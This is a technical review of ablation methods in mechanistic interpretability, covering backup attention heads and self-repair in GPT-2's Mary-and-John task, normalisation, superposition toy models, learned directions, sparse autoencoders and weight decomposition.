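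| Score used to rank the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of cutting the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best slope-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of cutting the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

The eight backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 pairs. The growth score ranked the backup above the other head in about 1,001 of them, an AUC of 0.941, while the best importance score from the intact model did so in about 708. Because backups are rare, a high AUC can still come with many false alarms. Four of the growth score's top eight heads were documented backups, as were about six of its top 20. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real backups that fell below Wang and colleagues' cutoff.

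The growth in the backups depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is damaged. To test whether any serious damage would make the same heads more important, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the logit difference, overall change in the model's output and average layer. Using each of these as the primary set on new prompts gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers.

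The backups' growth alone does not prove that they repair anything, so Gong and colleagues cut the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond, so their response accounts for some of the repair.

The method has less support outside this task. Growth scores correlated positively with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.123. A researcher could use the scores to shortlist heads, but would still have to test each head on the list.

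### Why a dormant backup is hard to see

Gong and colleagues also proved that no amount of care in measuring heads one at a time would be enough. Suppose that a task score is

score = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

where *q* is 1 if the primary component is working and 0 if it is cut, and *b* is 1 if the backup is working and 0 if it is cut. A third component, *n*, is also active but has no influence on the score. The possible results are:

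| What is cut | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup *b* | 1 |
| Irrelevant component *n* | 1 |
| Primary component | 1 |
| Primary component and *b* | 0 |
| Primary component and *n* | 1 |

In the intact model, *b* and *n* are equally active, and cutting either one has no effect. The slope of the score with respect to *b* is 1 − *q*, which is 0 while the primary component works, and the slope with respect to *n* is always 0. Any measure computed only from a component's own activation, slope and single-ablation effect therefore gives *b* and *n* the same value. The two differ only once the primary component is removed.

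An intact model can still offer some clues that the proof does not rule out. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers, the AUC was 0.93, almost as good as the growth score. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to "Mary" from the end of the sentence gave 0.96. Both rankings use knowledge of the primary heads or of what they do, which the proof excludes. They are easy ways to find possible backups, but a head can be active alongside the name movers without being able to replace them. When Gong and colleagues cut the top eight heads from each list along with the name movers, the growth list reproduced the effect of cutting the documented backups more closely than the activity list did.

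### What patching one head measures

Compensation also affects activation patching, where the effects of corrupting a head and of restoring it differ by the head's interaction with the rest of the model. For name mover 9.9, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction of −2.28. Restoring 9.9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.57 when every other head is processing a sentence with unrelated names, but corrupting it in a normal run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29.

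The size of the interaction has an upper limit:

size of interaction ≤ change in the head's output × change in the signals that bypass it × greatest curvature of the later computation

The curvature is how far the model's response to these changes departs from a straight line. If the later layers just added the two changes together, there would be no interaction, and corrupting and restoring would give the same result.

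Interactions between whole groups of heads can be large enough to make a bigger cut less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with outputs from prompts with three unrelated names:

| Heads cut | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Cutting every head did less damage than cutting the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompts. The heads outside the circuit help while it is intact, but they push the model toward the wrong name once it is gone, so removing them as well improves the score by about 1.1. Cutting a whole circuit therefore does not necessarily produce the model's lowest score, and if cutting two parts does less harm than cutting one of them, the cause may not be a coding mistake.

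Vaidyanathan and colleagues report two kinds of interaction, and redundancy gives them opposite signs. The interaction between one head and the rest of the model uses the same sign as the four-condition formula, so it is negative when the two can replace each other. For components cut together, they define the interaction as the damage beyond the sum of the separate effects, so redundancy makes it positive. If either of two parts is enough for a task, their interaction is −1 by the four-condition formula but +1 by this definition.

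### Is it the scale of the output?

Some apparent compensation can happen without any remaining component changing its output. Just before computing the logits, a transformer normalises the final vector by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens this vector, because the head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges whatever is left.

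Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect for a head with no later components to respond to it:

change in logit = (*S* ÷ *S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S* ÷ *S′*) × change in the head's direct effect

*S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it. If the right answer has a logit of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and *S* ÷ *S′* is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. It would have fallen by 0.5 if the divisor had stayed the same, so a drop of about 2% in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss.

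Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for about 30% of self-repair. The share depends on how the researcher ablates the component. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it helped most, the normalisation divisor shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% of the time with means, and always with zeros. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the right answer, even though the head had been supporting that answer.

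The effect of normalisation also depends on the choice of score. Normalisation enlarges a logit difference by the same percentage as a logit, but the difference is usually smaller, so the increase is smaller too. With a logit difference of 2.57, a 2% enlargement adds only about 0.05. Gong and colleagues measured the contribution more directly by running the ablated model with the divisors fixed at their values from the intact run. The eight backups kept 81% of their growth, so normalisation explains a small part of it. The AUC rose to 0.983 because the other heads' apparent growth shrank more.

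Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the loss of the name movers. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and 10.0 comes later, so they receive no output from the name movers. Their outputs are therefore the same before and after the cut. If they have a larger effect afterwards, the reason must be normalisation or a change in some later component.

### Backups or brakes?

Rushing and Nanda found another source of repair in MLP layers, where a few neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output. When the head is removed, these neurons cancel less. Which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt. The amount of repair also varied, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a useful head improved the answer. They doubted that one mechanism could explain all of this.

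Ahmad and colleagues argue that one can. In their view, nothing switches on after an ablation. Certain components oppose a signal all the time, and an ablation shows what happens when there is less signal to oppose. They tested this on a task in which four models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied that signal along the dose scale, where +1 leaves it intact, 0 makes it neutral and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

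contribution = constant + slope × dose

Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and their responses were close to linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. For 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, so these units contributed more to the right verdict as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights, while the other 16 reinforced the signal.

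One neuron in a Gemma model, for example, lowered the preference for the right verdict by about 2.1 in the intact model, summed over true and false statements. When the main signal was fully reversed, the neuron raised that preference by about 1.1. A straight line between those points gives an effect of −0.5 when the signal is removed (a dose of 0), so the neuron would still slightly lower the preference. A researcher whose ablation reversed the signal instead of just removing it would see the neuron supporting the right answer and might call it a backup.

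This is good evidence against a switch, which would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then jump. It is weaker evidence that the relationship is exactly linear, because the two predicted doses lay between the doses used for the fit, where a gentle curve would look much the same. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other units.

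Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they audited. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because deleting a signal usually shortens the final vector, while reversing one does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their figure does not apply to deletions.

They then repeated the test on the Mary and John task, reversing the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Two, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded. The response of the remaining head, 11.10, followed a curve, apparently because much of the signal reached it through 10.7. When the researchers also fixed 10.7 at its value for the reversed signal, 11.10 responded linearly.

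Vaidyanathan and colleagues had measured many of the same heads in a different way, by corrupting each one with the name movers present and with them ablated. Despite the different methods, the results mostly agree:

| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Change in its effect when the name movers are cut | Slope found by Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | 0.02 or less | Signal cannot reach it |
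| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.02 or less | About 0 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.02 or less | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | Rises by 0.10 | About 0 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | Rises by 0.07 | −0.02 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | From 0.05 to 0.31 | −0.08 |
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | From −0.36 to 0.24 | −0.13 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | From −1.25 to 0.27 | −0.89 |

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers barely change when the name movers are removed. They already do a similar job in the intact model, so they are closer to extra name movers than to reserves. The largest changes are in heads 10.7 and 11.2, which work against the right answer in the intact model. An earlier study found that head 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting "Mary".

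On this task, the evidence favours Ahmad and colleagues about the biggest effects, but their term "counterweight" covers heads that behave differently. They apply it to any head with a negative slope, including 10.2, which helps a little in the intact model and much more after the cut. Head 10.2 would ordinarily be called a backup, even if its help grows smoothly, whereas 10.7 is closer to a brake.

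A brake can also produce the same interaction as a backup. In these toy cases, A is the primary component. In the second row, A adds 2 to the score while B subtracts half of whatever A adds:

| Role of B | Intact | A cut | B cut | Both cut | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brake on A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

When B is a brake, cutting A lowers the score by only 1 although A was adding 2, which looks like self-repair. Extra damage from a double cut therefore doesn't prove that B is a backup. Cutting B alone distinguishes a brake from a backup, because removing a brake improves the score. Conditional co-ablation also distinguishes them, but it finds only backups. Cutting a brake has less effect once the primary component is gone, so the brake gets a negative growth score and falls to the bottom of the ranking. A researcher who wants to account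 for all of the repair has to look at both ends of the ranking.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A complete ablation measures a head's contribution at two points, with the primary signal present and with it absent. Reducing the signal in steps gives more information. In this invented example, the contribution of each head rises by 1 in total:

| Name-mover signal remaining | Switch | Gradual backup | Brake |
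|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can identify the switch by the shape of its curve. The gradual backup and the brake both follow a straight line with the same slope, so we have to tell them apart by their starting values. A straight line alone therefore cannot show that a head was already opposing the answer.

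Gong and colleagues ran part of this test when they scaled down all three name movers together. The average damage from cutting one of the eight backups rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with them completely removed. The increases are almost equal, and cutting a backup does some damage even when the name movers are intact, so on average these heads behave like gradual backups that are already slightly active.

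However, the average over eight heads and 96 prompts could rise smoothly even if every backup switched on abruptly, at a different signal level on each prompt. A decisive test would plot each head's response on individual prompts as the signal was reduced in small steps from intact to neutral. The steps would stop at neutral because going further would reverse the signal instead of removing it. Running every step with the normalisation divisors fixed at their intact values would eliminate any rise due to rescaling. Holding a head at its intact output while the signal fell would show whether its response contributed to the repair.

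### The number of combinations

All of these tests start from a known set of primary components. Gong and colleagues already knew the three name movers, so they needed 283 passes through their prompts to score every other head, two for each of the 141 candidates and one with only the name movers removed. Testing each candidate with one name mover at a time would have taken 567 passes and missed any effect that appears only when two or three name movers are removed together.

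If nobody knew the primary set, a researcher could in principle repeat the scan for every set of three heads, but the search would take about 69 million passes even if they measured the intact effects only once.

Knowing in advance which heads are worth testing together would help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using each head's interaction with the rest of the model to guide the search, but their own results show that this measure can mislead. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have the negative interaction expected of backups, yet their effects hardly change when the name movers are cut. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grows sixfold when they are cut. Researchers cannot work out from a single number for each head which other heads it interacts with.

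Grouping heads by what they do works better, and it is how Wang and colleagues found the backups. They suspected that each type of head had several copies, so they cut all the name movers at once. But cutting whole groups can also miss important combinations. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to behave like the full model whichever of the circuit's heads they removed from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tried a sample. They found only small discrepancies when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. When they instead built up subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the discrepancy as large as possible, they found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those subsets mixed heads from several groups in combinations that researchers would be unlikely to think of testing.

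## When one component serves many functions

Cutting a component that does many jobs disturbs all of them. A feature is a property of the input that a network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to work through by hand.

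### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features, A, B and C. It gives each feature a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When B is present with strength 1, neuron 1 holds −0.5 and neuron 2 holds 0.87. If several features are present, the network adds their directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes this as *x* = *Wf*, where *f* lists the strengths of the features, *W* contains their directions and *x* is the pair of neuron values.

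To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero. When only B is present, the reading for B is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the readings for A and C are both −0.5, which becomes 0. The network therefore perfectly recovers any feature that appears alone, although it has more features than neurons.

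A researcher who wants to remove B has two obvious options. One is to set neuron 2 to zero, since B relies mostly on that neuron. The other is to remove B's direction *d* from the neuron values:

new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *d*) × *d*

Here *x* · *d* is the reading for B before the cutoff at zero. The table gives the readings for A, B and C, in that order, when one feature is present:

| Feature present | Nothing cut | Neuron 2 set to zero | B's direction removed |
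|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

Setting neuron 2 to zero doesn't affect A, but the network can no longer tell B from C. Mean ablation would do the same if B and C were equally common, because neuron 2's average would be zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that overlap between two directions causes little trouble when their product is negative, because the cutoff removes the false reading, but a positive product lets it through. Every pair of directions in the intact network has a product of −0.5. Removing neuron 2 changes the product for B and C to +0.25.

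Removing B's direction eliminates B, but A and C each lose a quarter of their strength, because the loss is the square of the overlap (0.5²). In a network with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles, and a feature with an overlap of 0.05 loses only 0.25%, but many more features can be harmed. If *M* features share *N* dimensions, removing one direction makes the others lose at least *M* ÷ *N* − 1 in total, averaged over the choice of direction. For three features in two dimensions that is 0.5, the two quarters in the table. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 9, or less than 0.1% per feature if the loss is evenly spread. Testing one or two other tasks would probably miss this loss.

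The side effect can also change sign. When A and B are both present, each measures only 0.5 because they interfere. Removing B's direction then raises A to 0.75. The same removal therefore weakens A on prompts without B and strengthens it on prompts with B, so the average effect on A across both kinds of prompt could be near zero.

### Why sharing pays

A network could avoid this by giving A and B a neuron each and not storing C. Whether that is better depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each is present independently with probability *p*. The shared arrangement makes no errors when one feature is present. When two are present, each is read at half its true strength, and when all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. The average squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Dropping C produces a squared error of 1 whenever C is present, or *p* on average.

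| How often each feature occurs | Error when three features share | Error when C is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Sharing is slightly worse for common features and far better for rare ones, and most of what a language model needs to represent is rare in any given text. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

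They also point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model has room for a great many features. But they were very unsure how much of the toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

### Other reasons for having several roles

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when the network has enough neurons to represent them separately. Suppose two neurons store two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron carries part of both features, so cutting either neuron harms both. But the directions are at right angles, so removing the activity along one direction leaves the other feature intact. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, cite evidence that a network's random starting weights can produce neurons that respond to several features even when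 the network has enough capacity to keep those features apart.

A component may also do one job that many tasks need. Li and Subramani studied a Llama model in which all six of their tasks shared 17 components, three of them attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, giving it 7.9 times as much attention as the prompt. The other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. A finer ablation would not separate these tasks, because they depend on the same operation.

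Some neurons seem to mix features only because words have several meanings. A neuron that responds to "match" in texts about football and texts about fire may simply respond to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separated neurons that respond to one sense of a word from neurons that do not distinguish the senses. It tested 53 words in GPT-2, using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Ablating the same number of undiscriminating neurons changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. The model therefore keeps the senses partly apart, but a researcher could not discover this by looking only at the undiscriminating neurons.

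### False dissociations and false associations

The two-neuron network can produce a textbook double dissociation that leads to a wrong conclusion. Here are the readings for A and B, each measured when it is the only feature present:

| Condition | Reading for A | Reading for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cut | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 cut | 0 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 cut | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both cut | 0 | 0 |

If a task succeeds whenever its reading is above 0.5, the pattern is the same as Magendie's. Cutting neuron 1 abolishes A and spares B, and cutting neuron 2 does the opposite. The natural labels, "A" for neuron 1 and "B" for neuron 2, would be mistaken because a quarter of B's signal comes from neuron 1, and neuron 2 carries as much of C as it does of B. The graded readings reveal neuron 1's contribution to B, which drops to 0.75 when neuron 1 is cut, but detecting neuron 2's contribution to C requires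 testing C.

The same cuts might lead a researcher to mistake B and C for one function. Both features fall to 0.75 without neuron 1 and to 0.25 without neuron 2, so no combination of neuron cuts separates them. Removing directions instead of neurons does separate them. Without B's direction, B falls to 0 and C to 0.75, and without C's direction the figures are reversed. Two tasks that always fail together may therefore have only a component in common.

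Li and Subramani's results show how hard this is to judge in a real model. For each pair of tasks, they divided the important heads and MLP layers into those used by both tasks and those used by only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating those listed for only one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they were listed for. Addition was again the exception. When the components listed only for addition were ablated, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

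Shared MLP layers could mean that the tasks need the same general processing, or that they use different features in the same layers. Ablating whole layers cannot distinguish between these explanations. Since ablating individual neurons separated most of the same tasks, much of the overlap probably comes from different features in the same layers.

### Cutting part of a neuron's range

A more selective ablation replaces a neuron's value only when that value suggests that a particular feature is present. In the toy network, neuron 1 has a value of 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is. Replacing only values close to 1 removes A without affecting B or C.

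Haider and colleagues do this in language models. They collect a neuron's values on texts about one concept and compute

range = mean ± *τ* × standard deviation

where *τ* sets how wide the range is. They then mask the neuron only when its value falls inside the range. Compared with masking the whole neuron, this reduced the harm to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in a Llama model.

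The method depends on the features rarely occurring together. When A and B are both present, neuron 1 has a value of 0.5, which is typical of neither. The ranges also overlap a good deal in early layers, so the cut separates the two features less well there.

### Removing a single direction

Researchers must find a direction before they can remove it. A simple choice is the difference between the network's average activations on two kinds of prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a direction, adjusting it until copying the activation along it from one prompt into another changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction found this way can control the answer even when the network normally uses a different one.

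Their toy network copies a number *x* from input to output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)  output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

The input affects the output only through unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

We can now run the network on 1 and copy in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the runs, and copying along this diagonal adds half of that difference to each of the two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for an input of 5, although unit 3 still holds 1.

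An ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the diagonal direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero. A researcher would conclude that the direction is necessary. But setting units 1 and 2 to zero, which also removes any component along the diagonal, leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task about Mary and John. They looked for a direction that records which name comes first, and copied it from prompts with the names in the opposite order. If the copy works, the model should switch from "Mary" to "John". They searched the neurons of the MLP layer numbered 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it:

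| What they copied | Fall in the logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on anything later. The "disconnected part" is the portion of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions. When it was removed, the effect mostly disappeared, which suggested a dormant pathway.

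Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, even unit 3's direction has a disconnected part. When they removed that part and copied along the remainder, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The output was this low because the remainder was left at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5, but so does rescaling the remainder of the suspect diagonal, so the test fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling.

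Wu and colleagues also argued that switching 4.2% of answers is weak evidence, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that three components with an effect of that size would be enough to switch the answer. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure, not a problem.

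What survives the dispute is the comparison in the first two rows of the table. Copying the whole layer did not help, while copying one direction within it did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do more than the whole. They prove that if a change is divided among directions at right angles, the effects add up to the effect of the whole change, as long as the later computation is close to linear. The toy network is exactly linear:

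| Direction copied from the run on 5 | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Unit 3 | +4 |
| Unit 1 + unit 2 | +4 |
| Unit 1 − unit 2 | −4 |
| All three | +4 |

The suspect diagonal has its effect only because the copy leaves out the direction that normally cancels it. Makelov and colleagues had noted that one can describe the same situation as a dormant pathway or as two pathways that cancel. The numbers are identical under both descriptions, so experiments of this kind cannot show which is better.

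Tanyel and Ayvaz then asked why learned directions often have excessive effects. They trained DAS on the last state before the output, where copying the whole state must reproduce the other prompt's answer exactly. On film reviews, the learned direction moved a small Qwen model's answer 3.0 times as far as the whole state did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. In tests on 14 models, training the direction to match the true effect instead removed most of the excess. Deeper inside the networks, directions trained in the usual way could also change the answer from places where copying the whole state had no significant effect, largely by redirecting attention.

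They tested copying, so their figures do not apply directly to ablation. But they raise the possibility that a direction trained to remove a behaviour could suppress it by a route the model doesn't use, leaving the original route in place. A sensible precaution is to ablate the whole component as well. If removing one direction ruins performance on the task but removing the entire component does not, the first result is not good evidence that the task depends on that component.

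### Cutting learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for many directions at once. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

activation = constant + sum of (strength × direction) + error

A transcoder is similar, but it approximates an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. The researcher ablates a feature by subtracting its strength times its direction.

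Ablating an SAE feature can be cleaner than removing a direction, because the SAE sets weak or negative strengths to zero. In the two-neuron network, the reading step already works like an SAE. When only A is present, B has a strength of zero, so ablating B subtracts nothing and A stays at 1. Removing B's direction would lower A to 0.75.

Real dictionaries fall short of this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the error term as a major weakness. It is large enough to make models noticeably worse when they run on the rewritten activations, and it is partly predictable from the activation, so it is not just noise. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features reduced the model's performance to the level it had reached after 10% of its training. Ablating features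 leaves the error term in place, so the model can still use any information in it that a task needs.

A researcher should at least separate the damage done by the ablation from the damage done by the sparse autoencoder (SAE) itself. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) therefore uses a baseline run that includes the SAE with no features changed. A second run sets the suspected features to zero, and a third sets an equal number of random features to zero.

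The dictionary may also divide features badly. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature, such as French text, with narrow ones, such as French news and French recipes. In absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a narrower feature already represents the same information. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" might not activate on "snake" because the feature for snakes also encodes the first letter. Either problem can cause a false dissociation. Ablating the feature for French news would impair the model's performance on news but not on recipes, even if the model uses the same knowledge of French for both.

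*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a different worry, that ablating a feature does harm mainly by disturbing the one direction along which activations vary most. In nine models, researchers ablated the 50 most important features one at a time, then repeated the ablations while leaving that direction unchanged. The restricted ablations did 71% to 107% as much total damage, so most of the harm did not come from disturbing that direction.

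Given all this effort, it is surprising how little SAE features have improved on neurons:

- When Li and Subramani extended their comparison to SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the gap between ablating a task's own set and another task's was 28.3% of the original accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons.
- In the *MIB* benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than neurons at locating the variables a model uses. DAS did best, though Tanyel and Ayvaz's results suggest that some of its lead on such tests may come from its training objective. In a follow-up competition, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that could bend the space as well as rotate it did substantially better.
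- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully accounted for its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The neurons reproduced the choice nearly perfectly when the researchers set all the others to their averages, and setting just those 200 to their averages nearly abolished it. This was about as compact as the best sets of SAE features.

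Arora and colleagues got this result partly because they measured the values inside an MLP layer, before the layer mixes them into its output. These values gave sets about 100 times smaller than the output values did. Each neuron applies its own cutoff, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons, whereas nothing favours any particular direction in the output.

Neuron cuts can also have small side effects on the tasks that researchers check. When Han and colleagues cut the language neurons in one of the models they tested, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks but only 0.4 points in other domains. This is compatible with superposition, because if each neuron carries a little of many features, the harm to any one feature may be too small to change an answer. A cut that looks specific may therefore have slightly damaged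 many features that nobody measured.

### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues look for a model's parts in its weights, which stay the same across prompts, rather than in its activations. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

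A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training weakens the unimportant pieces and requires the model's predictions to stay the same. It can weaken a piece with importance 0 by any amount, including removing it completely, but must leave a piece with importance 1 whole. Other penalties keep the number of important pieces low.

Unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination, which is a much stricter requirement than being removable all at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would class both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so the stricter test counts both as important.

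Nobody can test every combination, so a 2025 version of the method, stochastic parameter decomposition, sampled them at random. The 2026 version also searches for the combinations that do the most harm and trains against those.

The researchers applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 mattered at a typical position. The table compares how well the model predicts text under different conditions:

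| Pieces present | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The small gaps in loss correspond to a lot of training, because a model improves only slightly late in training. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for harmful combinations of cuts. After 20 steps of search, the model's predictions had moved 0.83 nats from the original's. After 160 steps they had moved 25.3 nats and no longer resembled the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete resistance would be desirable, but for now withstanding "any combination" is an aim that the decomposition has not met. A few cuts chosen in advance are probably safe, but a search over many combinations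 could well find one that breaks the model for reasons unrelated to the task.

The method seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers gave it room for up to eight times as many pieces, it still used only 6,500 to 7,000 in each run, whereas transcoders used almost all of theirs. A narrow piece for French news alone would fail the training test, because the other French pieces would sometimes be switched on as well, making the signal too strong.

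It also found functions that no single attention head contains. In the model's second layer, two pieces together make heads attend to the most recent words. Both pieces are spread over several of the layer's six heads. Removing one of the two pieces sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other pieces had little effect. Ablating one head in that layer would remove part of this function and parts of several other functions.

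*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) questions whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. The two-neuron network supports this view. Cutting neuron 2 correctly shows that deleting it to save memory would harm both B and C, but the same cut gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know whether the network represents B and C separately.

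## Trying the method on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows in advance which parts of a language model perform which functions, so researchers can't easily tell when an ablation has led them to a wrong conclusion. They can check the method by applying it to systems they already understand, or by building networks in which they have chosen where an ability will be located.

### A computer chip

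Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated a chip as if it were a brain. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

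| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two of the games fail | 385 |

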